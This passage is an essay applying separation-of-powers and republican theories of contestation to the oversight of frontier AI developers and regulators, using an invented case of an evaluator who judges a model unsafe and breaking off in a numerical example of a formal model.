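# Separation of powers in the oversight of AI developers and regulators

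## Who reviews, who revises and who can override

Under the separation of powers, one body makes the rules, another applies them and a third judges disputes about them, so that no single body does all three. The principle developed around governments, but the companies that build powerful AI systems and the agencies that regulate them raise the same question: when one of them makes a choice that affects public safety, who else can review it, and who can change it?

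A safety-relevant decision is one that changes the risk an AI system poses. Examples include decisions to train a model, deploy it or release it to the public, and a regulator's decision to set or waive a rule about these activities. Reviewing a decision means examining it and stating a finding on it, while revising it means stopping, changing or reversing it. A body can have broad power to review decisions without any power to revise them. A decision-maker overrides an outside reviewer when it continues with a decision, or restores it, despite the reviewer's adverse finding.

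### A model that an evaluator judges unsafe

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in thirty days and gives an outside testing organisation access on day 1. On day 18, with twelve days left, the testers report that the model, with a little extra prompting, will guide an untrained person through an attack on a water utility's control systems. They judge the release unsafe. The developer's staff disagree because they believe their filters will catch nearly all such requests.

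The case is invented, but each party in it has real counterparts. The company is a frontier developer, which trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because such capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not know about them until someone tests the model. The tester here is a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. An embedded evaluator does the same work with continuing access inside the developer's offices and systems. A regulator is a public agency that gets its powers from a legislature, applies rules to developers and often writes those rules too. Courts decide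 what the statutes require and whether the regulator has kept within them, and voters choose the legislators.

What each party can do about the release varies by country, but the table below shows the usual position. Public agencies have two rows because some have only the access a developer chooses to give them.

| Party | See the evidence? | Object publicly? | Delay the release? | Reverse it? | Punish it afterwards? |
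|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, at will | Yes, while it runs the model itself | Only its own staff |
| Third-party evaluator | What the developer shows it | Yes, unless its contract forbids this | Only by persuasion | No | No |
| Agency with voluntary access | What the developer offers | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Only by persuasion | No | Only under other laws |
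| Regulator with power over releases | What it can demand | Yes | Yes | Yes, by ordering a withdrawal | Yes, where a statute provides penalties |
| Legislature | What it can compel witnesses to produce | Yes | Only by passing a law | Only by passing a law | Mostly by setting penalties for later cases |
| Courts | What the parties put before them | In a judgment | Yes, if someone with the right to sue does so | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
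| Voters | What becomes public | Yes | No | Rarely, by ballot measure | They can remove officials |

An evaluator knows more about a model's dangers than anyone else outside the company but can do almost nothing about them. Courts can stop a release, but only after someone sues, and they rely on the litigants for information. Voters are the last to see the evidence, and their tools are the least suited to judging a single model. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, for example, they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

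The "reverse it" column also depends on how the developer releases the model. If customers reach it through the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes an American proposal under which the Department of Homeland Security could order such a shutdown in certain emergencies. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone may hold a copy and no order will recall them all, so the only useful revision is to delay the release.

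### Separation of powers and checks and balances

Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, distinguished separation of powers from checks and balances, two terms that people often use interchangeably. On his account, separation of powers assigns different functions to different bodies. Checks and balances require one body to agree to another's actions, which lets the first block the second. He distinguished both from the division of power, the simpler principle that too much power should not be concentrated in any one place.

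The release example shows that separation and checks don't always occur together. If a legislature writes the safety standard, the evaluator tests the model against it, and the developer decides on release, but none has power over the others, the functions are separate and the developer still releases the model on day 30. If two agencies each write standards, test models and rule on releases, and each can veto the other, there is a check but hardly any separation. Each agency in this second arrangement is a veto point, a body that must agree to a decision before it can take effect.

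Even if checks are what stop officials, Waldron defends separation because the state treats people better when it acts in stages. Before the state acts against someone, a legislature should have made a general rule that applies to everyone, and a court should have found that the person's conduct falls under it. In the example, this protects the developer as well as the public, because an official who dislikes the company cannot simply forbid its model. There has to be a rule about how much risk is too much, and a finding that this model exceeds the limit.

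The strict version of the doctrine, in which each branch of government performs only its own function, has few defenders. Kavanagh argues in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers* that no modern state has ever worked that way. Courts make procedural rules, legislatures settle disputes about their own privileges, and administrative agencies write rules, apply them and adjudicate. M. J. C. Vile likewise held in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers* that the doctrine had never supported a stable government on its own and that constitution-makers had always combined it with others, such as checks and balances. Kavanagh proposes a division of labour combined with supervision. She points out that if concentration of power were the only worry, a state could assign powers at random. Nobody wants that, because bodies differ in expertise, procedure and access to information. On this reasoning,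 an evaluator is well suited to establishing what a model can do, but poorly suited to deciding how much danger the public should accept for the sake of a useful product. An elected assembly is well suited to making that decision, but not to assessing the model.

Kavanagh also explains that outsiders should be involved because a body that reviews its own decision may be too biased or self-interested to check it meaningfully. Constitutional theory is about branches of the state, but a frontier developer can perform the functions of all three branches on a small scale. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI, a developer that signs up writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its own model and decides whether to proceed. Before release, it must justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory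 unit, and state whether outside evaluators' input informed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Even so, the evaluators' role under the code is to review, while the Commission has the power to revise. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it may request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

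### How a developer can override scrutiny

The most direct way for a developer to get around an unfavorable evaluation is to read the report and release the model anyway. This is enough when nobody outside the company can revise the decision. If somebody can, or if open defiance would embarrass the company, the developer can use less visible methods.

A developer can withhold information. In the example, it might give the testers only the version with every filter switched on, so that they never learn what the model does once a user gets round the filters. This prevents an adverse finding rather than defying one, but the effect on the release is the same. For testing after release, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* entitles independent evaluators to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safety measures, and the model's written intermediate reasoning where that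 exists. A developer without such a duty could withhold any of these.

The developer can also act before the review ends, by moving the release to day 15 or by handing over the model so late that day 30 arrives before the review is finished. The code separately lets a developer delay publication of an evaluator's findings for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. The developer may reasonably need that time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. But the rule covers models already on the market, so people may go on using the model for six weeks before they hear of the problem.

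A developer can also replace the reviewer, though this takes longer, by letting the evaluator's contract lapse and hiring another for the next model. It need not ask for a more positive report, because other evaluators can see what happened to the last one. Signatories of the code promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test released models and keep to certain conditions, which addresses part of the problem. Internal reviewers are even easier to remove. In 2023 OpenAI assigned research on keeping very capable AI systems aligned with human intentions to its Superalignment team. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that the team has since disbanded. The paper gives no reason, and an internal team is not an outside reviewer, so the episode shows little more than that such a team lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

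Suppose next that a state government has the power to halt the release. The developer can look for a friendlier forum. It can ask a federal court to strike down the state law, as Elon Musk's company xAI did with a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the US Department of Justice intervened in that case. The developer can also support preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft that would preempt some state rules for three years and could displace several states' laws on frontier developers. But changing forums lets the developer escape oversight only if the new forum lacks the powers the state had. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on negotiations over a draft that would override state AI laws and also give the federal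 government power to block a release.

Finally, a developer can lobby to change the rule itself. Before President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June 2026, some of his officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines before sale. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both the May draft and the final text ruled out that approach. Pillsbury adds that the White House reportedly edited the order in response to industry concerns, which suggests that lobbying had an effect but does not establish which change any company asked for. Developers sometimes ask for more regulation, too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require regular outside evaluation of the largest companies, presumably including Anthropic. The bill would also limit who can enforce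 rules on developers, by overriding some state laws and barring every federal agency except the Commerce Department from seeking to halt a model.

### How a regulator can do it

Regulators also make safety-relevant decisions and answer to outside reviewers. A variation on the day 18 example adds a rule, written by the regulator, that forbids the release of any model with the capability the testers found. In this version, the regulator's scientific advisers side with the evaluator.

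The regulator can waive the rule for this model if it judges the filters good enough. It can also settle with the developer under Article 93, which lets the European Commission accept a developer's promises to reduce a risk, make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This may well be the quickest route to a safer model, but the article gives the evaluator who raised the alarm no say in whether the promises are enough.

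Refusing to enforce a rule is harder to spot, because the rule stays on the books and a dropped investigation can look much like a slow one for a long time. Drawing on *New York Times* reporting, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling AI chips. Then lawyers for the chipmaker Nvidia contacted the agents, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in November 2026. Lawmakers complained that it should have acted sooner, and the department answered that it had followed proper procedure.

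Secrecy can also make decisions hard to challenge. The June order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, provides for classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determine which models cross the threshold. The secrecy has a purpose, since publishing such tests might help attackers. But it hinders contestation, in which the people affected by a decision challenge it in a forum the decision-maker does not control, because nobody can dispute a threshold without knowing what it is. Republican political theorists, whose ideal is non-domination, hold that people are unfree wherever they are subject to another's uncontrolled power. They would object to this arrangement even if the agency never misused its power. A legislature can sometimes break the secrecy.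 In November 2026 the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records, and Lau and colleagues report that these showed the Commerce Department approving nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers.

Finally, the regulator can dismiss its advisers or never appoint any. A recital to the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, provides that the AI Office should be able to bring in independent experts to evaluate models. This permits the office to consult experts but does not require it to. A regulator that does these things because it has come to serve the developers it reviews has been captured.

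### Two defaults

In the scenario so far, the developer releases the model on day 30 unless somebody stops it. This default favours the developer, who only has to wait. The evaluator has twelve days to find a body with the power to intervene, and that body needs the evidence, a legal ground and enough free staff to act.

If the developer instead needs approval before release, the model stays unreleased when nobody acts. The same people with the same evidence then produce the opposite outcome. The developer has a reason to share information, because withholding it risks getting no answer. An idle regulator now keeps useful models from being released, where before it let dangerous ones out. Adding bodies that must agree makes a release harder to stop when release is the default, but harder to make when approval is required. Requiring prior approval does not solve the problem of overrides, because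 a regulator can still grant approval for bad reasons or refuse it for secret ones, and a developer can still lobby.

Anderljung and colleagues described two options in 2023: a supervisory authority that identifies and penalises breaches, or a licence for deploying a frontier model and perhaps for developing one. They warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly. Other writers often leave open the question of when to intervene. Narayanan and colleagues dropped it from their comparison of five American governance proposals because the proposals rarely discussed how to sequence their measures.

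Proposals from 2026 are easier to classify by how much control they give the government over a model's release. Under the June order, release is the default. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, and the order authorises no mandatory licence. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it builds, which a later government could presumably use for something stricter. Anthropic's draft keeps the same default, with a narrow exception. If the evaluator in the example classed the danger as imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which brings the example to day 21. The department would then have nine days to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion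 in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A finding of "unsafe" would not be enough. By contrast, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, described in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, would require government approval before a company could deploy a qualifying advanced model.

A law can also combine the two defaults. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 House bill that would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying. This is close to prior approval, except that the developer could deploy anyway if the government missed its deadline. An understaffed reviewer could therefore help the developer as much as a lenient one, and a legislature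 could undo the check by cutting the reviewer's budget, without changing the law.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Political theory can explain why an override is wrong even when it causes no harm, but not whether a given arrangement prevents overrides. Formal models derive reviewers' behavior from assumptions about what the reviewers know and want. These models are good for showing that an effect is possible, including unwelcome effects (a second reviewer might make the first less careful), but they don't show how large it is in practice.

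Experiments can isolate a cause. If researchers randomly assign who pays each inspector and the inspectors' reports then differ, the source of payment is the likely reason. The result is hard to apply to AI, though, because someone who inspects factories works under different pressures from someone who tests a model worth billions. Case histories from other hazardous industries show how engineers, managers and officials behaved under real pressure over months or years. But inquiries mostly follow disasters, so overrides that ended harmlessly are rarely recorded. Direct observation of AI oversight doesn't require applying findings from another industry, but it covers only a few years and a handful of companies, and those companies still control much of the record.

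## Republican accounts of contestation

The claim that an override can be wrong even when nobody comes to harm rests on an old example of a slave with a kind master. The master lets the slave choose his own work and company, and may go years without giving an order or punishing him. Thinkers in the republican tradition, which runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the American founders, hold that the slave is never free, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could not prevent it. If freedom only means that nobody is interfering with you, the slave is free for as long as the master stays kind.

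Philip Pettit, a philosopher who has done much to revive this tradition, builds a theory of government on the example. Pettit's *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards* (2019) quotes a radical English tract of the eighteenth century that defined slavery as living "at the mere mercy of another". Silva (2015), in *Non-domination and Political Institutions*, explains how this view differs from Isaiah Berlin's better-known idea of liberty as non-interference. In the republican view, freedom depends on whether somebody holds power over you that you don't control. A person can therefore be dominated without interference, as the slave is, while a law that serves interests its subjects share and can openly avow interferes with them without dominating them.

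The slave would remain unfree even if the master's character improved or he were paid to behave well, since he could still change his mind. Pettit asks instead for protection that hinders or deters interference, such as a legal penalty, even if it doesn't make interference impossible. His rough test is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. This test doesn't specify how strong the deterrent must be, which matters when the powerful party is a very rich company, because a fine that would deter a small firm may be an ordinary expense for a large one.

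### The state as a second master

The state has to write and enforce the laws that restrain private masters, but it could also dominate people itself, because it can tax, fine and imprison them. Roman usage distinguished *dominium*, private power, from *imperium*, the public power of the state. Pettit takes from Richard Price, an eighteenth-century mathematician and radical, the argument that a benevolent government has the same defect as a benevolent slaveholder. If it can change the rules at its discretion, its subjects depend on its good will.

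This rules out the common practice of justifying authority by its results. Pettit, in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, compares theories that ground a state's right to rule in the benefits it provides, in merit, or in the requirement that its will not dominate the people it governs. He favours the last, in a version that gives people control over what the state does. An AI agency full of brilliant and honest scientists would do well on merit, and on benefits if it prevented accidents, but by Pettit's reasoning it would still fall short if nobody outside could make it reconsider.

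He is concerned with how a state makes its decisions, and does not count its mere existence as domination. In a world already divided into states, abolishing one would only let another take over its territory, and most people would rather live under their own.

### Authors and editors

Elections give people some control over those decisions, and Pettit thinks they are indispensable but incomplete. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) distinguishes two mistakes a government can make. It can overlook a policy that the community's shared reasons would support (a false negative), or adopt one that serves only a faction (a false positive). Elections help prevent false negatives because rival politicians look for proposals that will win votes. They do much less to prevent false positives, because a majority can vote for its own interest against a minority's,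 and insiders with office, money or connections can shape policy to serve their interests without voters noticing.

People need to be able to challenge particular decisions to catch factional policies. Pettit compares voters to a newspaper's author and those who challenge decisions to its editor. Voters collectively author the laws through their representatives, and individuals and groups then edit them. An editor exercises interventional control by striking out a paragraph, and inhibitory control when the author leaves it out because they expect trouble. Even when the piece runs unchanged, the editor has virtual control, because they could have stopped it and share responsibility for it.

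Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) lists a basis, a channel and a forum as the requirements for contestation. The decision-maker must have acted on reasons that others can dispute, the people affected must have a way to lodge the dispute, and an institution must give it a proper hearing. In the earlier example of a model that can guide an attack on a water utility, the evaluator's report on day 18 provides a basis if the developer also explains why it disagrees. The utility's customers have no channel, because they are not party to the evaluator's contract and have probably never heard of the model. They also have no obvious forum, at least until an attack causes a loss that somebody can sue over.

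The 2002 paper lists the social conditions that even a well-designed procedure needs to work. People must agree that certain considerations are relevant, even if they weigh them differently. Government must be open enough for outsiders to see what it is doing and why. Groups that distrust each other must still trust the forum. AI strains the first condition because people disagree about whether a small chance of catastrophe from a future model is relevant at all. The classified test thresholds in the American executive order of June 2026 are hard to reconcile with the openness condition.

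Waiting for complaints is also slow, so Pettit adds measures that work in advance. A constitution can put some actions off limits. Where politicians' temptations are strongest, a legislature can hand the decision to a body at arm's length from them, as many countries do with interest rates and electoral boundaries. It can also require officials to consult the public before they act. Pettit admits that organised lobbies often have too much influence in consultations, and suggests bringing together a random sample of people, letting them study the question and recording their informed views. He leaves the design of all these measures open. For instance, he leaves it to empirical research to settle whether courts should be able to strike down laws.

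### When influence becomes control

Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012) distinguishes influencing a process from controlling it, which also requires pushing it in the intended direction. Silva borrows Pettit's example of an ordinary citizen who steps into a busy junction and starts directing traffic. He influences the traffic because some drivers obey him, but many don't, and the jam may well get worse. Similarly, an evaluator with no power over releases may change what the developer does through its report without reliably making the release safer.

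Pettit's *Democratic control* (2013), a chapter of the same book, states that popular influence must be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. Silva explains each term. Influence is individualised when every citizen has equal access to it. Equal votes are not enough, because the same minority may lose every time, so people also need ways to contest decisions as individuals. Influence is unconditioned when it doesn't depend on officials or anyone else being willing to tolerate it. It is efficacious when even those who dislike a decision can accept that decision as legitimate.

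Pettit calls his rule of thumb for this last requirement the tough-luck test. Someone who learns that the government will build a prison or an airport near her home will be unhappy about it. If she has good reason to think that officials favoured another district, she will resent the decision. If she shared equally in controlling how the government chose, she can regard it as bad luck, much like a natural disaster. The test depends on whether people have reason for resentment. Whether they feel resentment is a poor guide to that where secrecy is common, because people don't resent decisions they have never heard of.

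Voluntary testing of AI models fails the requirement that influence be unconditioned. If a developer can withdraw an evaluator's access, the evaluator depends on the developer's goodwill, however generous that access is. The same is true of an embedded evaluator whose building pass the company can cancel. Pettit's own institutions may fail too. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy*, a conference paper, objects that he overlooks the power elected legislators hold over ordinary citizens, and that equal influence would require lowering the social and economic barriers to winning a seat. This criticism seems fair, since a citizen who wants a law on model releases usually has to find a legislator willing to take it up.

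In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit (2024) divides the controls that people can use into disciplinary, contestatory and selectional types. The right-hand column below applies them to a regulator that waives its own rule against releasing a dangerous model.

| Control | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary | Legal limits on officials, and duties to give reasons | The regulator must publish its grounds for the waiver |
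| Contestatory | Lawsuits, protest, the press, campaign groups, ombudsmen, and authorities that check one another | A consumer group challenges the waiver in court |
| Selectional | Elections, and open procedures for appointing other officials | Legislators question the next head of the agency about the waiver before they confirm her |

People can use some of these levers themselves but rely on intermediaries such as auditors for others. Pettit attaches even more importance to unused levers. A rider who lets the horse find its own way but is ready to pull the reins still controls where it goes. Similarly, officials who know that the public could act against them will censor themselves, so the public exercises virtual control without acting.

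An unused power is, by itself, weak evidence that anyone is under control. If a regulator has never ordered a company to withdraw a model, developers may be behaving well because they fear such an order, or they may have concluded that no order will ever come. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to look inside the companies for launches that managers dropped on legal advice, or compare behaviour before and after the regulator gained the power.

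### Separating powers inside and around companies

Most of the theory so far concerns the state. John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist who has written with Pettit, extended it to business. Pettit, in *A republican dispersion of powers*, credits him with an influential contribution to the republican idea of separating and sharing power. Braithwaite's 1997 article "On speaking softly and carrying big sticks" argues that a doctrine concerned with abuses of power should extend beyond the branches of government to private corporations, because their power can also dominate people. On this view, power needs to be separated within companies as well as between companies and the bodies that oversee them. A developer following this advice might have its safety testers report directly to the board, so that a manager whose bonus depends on the launch could not edit their findings. But the board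 could undo that arrangement at any time, so the testers' influence would still depend on the company's willingness.

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and Braithwaite had already proposed an outside check in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Regulators often get better results by cooperating with firms they deal with repeatedly, but repeated dealings also make capture easier. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was tripartism, which brings a public-interest group, such as a consumer or environmental organisation, into the relationship. The group gets the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. Rival groups can compete for the role, so a group that grows too friendly with the firm risks losing it.

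In the water-utility example, the group would read the evaluator's report when the regulator did. If the regulator offered to settle in return for better filters, the group could object during the negotiations, and if the regulator dropped the case, the group could take it to court. A settlement under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the evaluator no comparable role.

Tripartism also has drawbacks. A report on how a model attacks a water system is useful to attackers, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. A public interest group might also sue over trivial breaches to please its donors. Someone would have to control access to dangerous findings, which would give them some power over the group.

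Another proposal is to make monitoring a separate branch of government. Taiwan's constitution has a Control Yuan, which investigates and can impeach officials, and the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed an "integrity branch" in 2000. Pettit describes a similar device, which he calls outsourcing, in which a legislature or administration hands part of its work to a more or less independent agency. Some of these agencies supply information, like a statistics bureau, while others make decisions, like a central bank, or monitor other bodies, like an inspectorate. He says an agency's independence depends on how far the body that set it up can resist its judgments, formally or in practice. By that measure, making AI evaluators a fourth branch would achieve little if governments and developers could still ignore their findings.

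### Where the last word should lie

Pettit lets unelected bodies, including courts, correct elected ones. Richard Bellamy shares Pettit's view of freedom but rejects this conclusion. As Silva explains, Bellamy objects to legal constitutionalism, which protects rights through a written constitution and relies on judges to interpret it impartially. He doubts that there are common interests that all reasonable people would recognise if they argued in a setting free of politics. If he is right, a judge who claims to defend the common interest imposes one contested view of it on citizens who had no equal say. Bellamy's alternative, political constitutionalism, relies on elections with equal votes, competition between parties, and legislatures.

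Bellamy's argument is strong when the question is where to set a limit on AI risk, because citizens reasonably differ over how much danger to accept for the sake of better medicines, and judges have no special competence to settle the matter. It is weaker when the complaint is that an agency hid evidence or broke its own rule, because a court can establish this without deciding how much risk the public should accept. It also gives little reason to object to judges enforcing a limit that a legislature has chosen.

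Jeremy Waldron argued that the state should make a general rule and have a court apply it before acting against anyone, but he also criticizes judicial review of legislation. These positions are compatible because he gives courts an indispensable stage in the process but not the power to strike down the rule. The separation of functions he defends also covers every decision, including the ones nobody notices, whereas contestation begins only when somebody objects.

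John McCormick worries more about who gets into office. White (2014), in *Republicanism*, discusses McCormick's "Machiavellian democracy" alongside Pettit's theory and warns that capitalist societies always risk oligarchy. McCormick's *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011) draws on the tribunes of ancient Rome, whom the common people elected to block the acts of the elite. He argues that modern elections favour the wealthy and well known. He proposes an American tribunate of 51 ordinary citizens, chosen by lottery for one-year terms, that would exclude the rich and political office-holders. Each year it could veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision.

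Silva reports that Pettit prefers elected assemblies to ones chosen by lot, because the people would find it difficult to control a randomly chosen body that both raised and answered legislative questions without ever facing voters. This worry is reasonable for an assembly with full legislative power, but less so for a tribunate that can only issue a few vetoes a year. For AI, the greater difficulty is expertise. The tribunate's 51 members would need specialists to explain what a model could do, and many specialists have worked for developers. Three vetoes a year would also be a crude check on companies that can release another model every few months.

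### Objections to dispersing power at all

Bellamy and McCormick disagree with Pettit about which institutions should check which. Other critics think dividing power is a mistake in itself, and Pettit answers three of their objections in his 2024 paper.

The sovereignty objection goes back to Jean Bodin, who wrote in France in 1576, soon after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants. Bodin reasoned that laws are commands and that commands need a commander. If the commander were not a single agent, the laws might contradict each other. Pettit states the argument as two premises, that a functioning state must have a sovereign and that a state with divided powers has none. He accepts the first and denies the second, because the state as a whole can be the sovereign. Bodin's mistake resembles that of Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who has seen all the colleges and asks where the university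 is.

The reply to Bodin depends on the parts working under rules that produce a reasonably coherent body of law. Oxford's colleges have such rules. A developer in California, the federal government in Washington and the AI Office in Brussels have no common set, and even within the United States the dispute over preemption is partly about what the rules between state and federal law should be. *Contestatory Citizenship; Deliberative Denizenship* addresses a world like this, where power is spread across networks and no longer concentrated in the state, and finds Pettit's framework serviceable. That may hold for the ideal of contestation, but the reply to Bodin is harder to apply because a loose network of companies and governments does not form a single agent.

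In populist politics, the standard democratic objection to a court or watchdog is "Who elected them?" On this view, the people control their government by electing a leader, so anyone who obstructs the leader obstructs the people. Pettit replies that a vote does not reveal a single popular will. The same electorate can produce different winners under different district boundaries or voting rules, and it may collectively prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He returns to an older Greek sense of democracy, in which ordinary people hold considerable power by whatever means, which can include lawsuits and protests.

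A puzzle about majority voting also explains why Pettit prefers representatives to government by referendum. His 2002 paper presents it with abstract propositions, and the table adapts it to three commissioners voting on whether to release a model.

| | The model can guide an attack | If it can, the release must stop | The release must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner A | Yes | No | No |
| Commissioner B | No | Yes | No |
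| Commissioner C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each commissioner is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. Pettit and Christian List proved that no voting procedure that treats all voters and all issues even-handedly can rule out such results for every possible set of opinions. This matters for contestation because a challenger needs a line of reasoning to attack, and the majority's positions don't form one. Three commissioners can notice the inconsistency and reconsider, but an electorate of millions voting on one referendum after another has no practical way to do so.

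These answers work better against populists than against Bellamy, who also wants limits on government. He objects that a successful lawsuit violates equality by giving one litigant and a few judges more say than everybody else. Pettit can reply that everyone has the right to sue, but few people can afford to litigate against a large company or a federal agency.

The efficiency objection is more practical. Hobbes warned that divided powers destroy each other, and a modern critic would add that too many veto points bring government to a halt, citing the United States as an example. Pettit concedes that the country has polarised voters, lobbying that favours the wealthy and sometimes crippling gridlock. He blames the radical form that the dispersion of power takes there, and argues that a moderate form avoids the worst of these problems.

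### Australia as the moderate case

His example is Australia, where voters elect legislators, who choose a prime minister from among themselves and must keep supporting that person or risk bringing down the government. One party or coalition therefore writes most of the laws. In the newspaper comparison, Australia has one effective author and many editors, including the courts, the audit office, the ombudsman and the anti-corruption commission. Americans elect their president separately, so members of Congress can defy the president without bringing down the government, and any of them may try to write a law or rewrite someone else's.

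Pettit traces several effects to this difference. The sponsors of an American bill keep adding clauses to win votes, which produces enormous laws that may not be coherent and that the courts then have to interpret. American legislators can block a measure the country needs and blame one another for its failure. American parties cannot promise a programme with much confidence because the content of each law depends on later bargaining, whereas an Australian party can commit to one before the election. Lobbyists in Washington may need to persuade only a few marginal legislators, while those in Canberra have to win over a party, the prime minister or the responsible minister.

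The mechanism is plausible, but Pettit calls the explanation tentative and says it needs empirical checking. Comparing two countries provides only a weak test, because they differ in other ways. For example, Australia requires its citizens to vote, and Pettit suggests that compulsory voting might reduce the imbalance between rich and poor in American politics. He also observes that polarisation, lobbying and gridlock have risen and fallen over American history. The separation between Congress and the president has existed throughout, so it cannot explain these changes on its own. Dispersed power may cause paralysis only when the parties are far apart.

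Australia can also deadlock, because the government may not control the Senate. In 1975 an opposition-controlled Senate held up the budget until the governor-general, the monarch's representative, dismissed the prime minister. Pettit answers that the two houses settle most of their standoffs, which is true, and one crisis doesn't refute him. His warning about proportional representation is more doubtful. He argues that a highly proportional electoral system, such as Israel's, fills parliament with small parties and brings it closer to the American extreme. But Denmark also has a proportional system, and its minority governments routinely pass laws with other parties' votes.

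Australia divides power and still governs effectively, so dividing power doesn't always lead to gridlock. But this doesn't show that another country would have less gridlock if it copied Australia.

Moderation can also both help and hinder a developer that wants to influence the law. In Washington, it can hope to block a safety bill by persuading a few legislators, but a bill it favours, such as one that preempts state rules, faces the same obstacles. In Canberra, convincing a minister may be enough either to stop a bill or to pass one. Pettit expects lobbying at that level to attract attention and to force the lobbyist to argue for the common good. This is true of public campaigns, but perhaps less so of a private meeting about a technical standard that few journalists understand.

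### Whether AI developers dominate the public

In a footnote, Pettit responds to philosophers who suggested that if domination means subjection to another's uncontrolled will, a robot ruler would end it, since a robot has no will of its own. They considered this absurd and took it to show that freedom requires a popular will. Pettit replies that somebody would have to install the robot and keep it running, and unless the people controlled whoever did this, they would still be dominated. The same reasoning applies to a model whose developer has trained it to treat everyone fairly. Because the developer can retrain the model, its users still depend on the developer's will, much as a slave depends on the will of a kind master.

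Anyone who claims that AI developers dominate the public has to identify the people concerned and the choices in which a developer can interfere, and show that neither those people nor anyone acting for them can penalize the developer for interfering. A company's size or the importance of its product doesn't establish any of this.

The case that a developer dominates its users is weak for someone who uses a chatbot and can switch to a rival tomorrow. It is stronger for a business that has built its service on one developer's model and would need a year to move. If the developer can change the terms or cut off access at will, and neither contract law nor competition protects the business, the business is at the developer's mercy in that part of its affairs. Pettit allows for domination this limited in scope. His example is an employer who can use a contract clause to stop a departing worker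 from taking a similar job elsewhere. Evaluators who depend on a developer's permission are in a comparable position, and their contracts could be used to prove that they are.

The water utility's customers are a harder case, although they have the most at stake. By releasing the model, the developer exposes them to the risk that a third party will interfere with their choices. It doesn't interfere with those choices itself, and Pettit defines domination by a power to interfere. A republican could plausibly reply that a company has others at its mercy when it alone decides what dangers they must live with. But this reply extends the theory from interference to the imposition of risk. The theory would then also apply to chemical plants and car makers, and a republican would have to explain why liability law and safety regulation are enough to control those companies but not AI developers.

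Developers sometimes argue that if they did not build powerful systems, a less careful rival would. Pettit makes a similar argument about the state, saying that if it ceased to exist, another state would take over its territory. But he uses this argument only to excuse the state's existence, and he still requires the people to control what the state does. If the argument works for developers, it excuses them for building the systems, but they still need just as much outside control over how they do it.

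## Formal models of divided authority

Republican theory explains why a developer should answer to somebody outside the company, but not whether two outside bodies would control it better than one. Economists and political scientists have studied that question with game theory, working out what self-interested players would do when they move in a given order. Most of their models concern governments, public utilities or hazardous factories, so the conclusions may not hold for AI.

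### Two bodies that must agree

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) conclude in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* that elections are not enough to discipline officials, because voters can dismiss a politician who steals from the treasury only after the money is gone. Their model includes voters, an executive and a legislature. Voters have to let politicians keep some private gain from office, which economists call a rent, so that staying in office is worth more to them than one big theft.

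A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the size of the rent depends on the structure of government. Suppose a government can raise at most $100 million a year, public services cost $40 million, and politicians value next year's money at 80% of this year's. A steady $20 million a year is then worth 20/(1 − 0.8), or $100 million, to a politician. A single ruler who can keep $20 million every year has no reason to take all $100 million at once and lose the next election.

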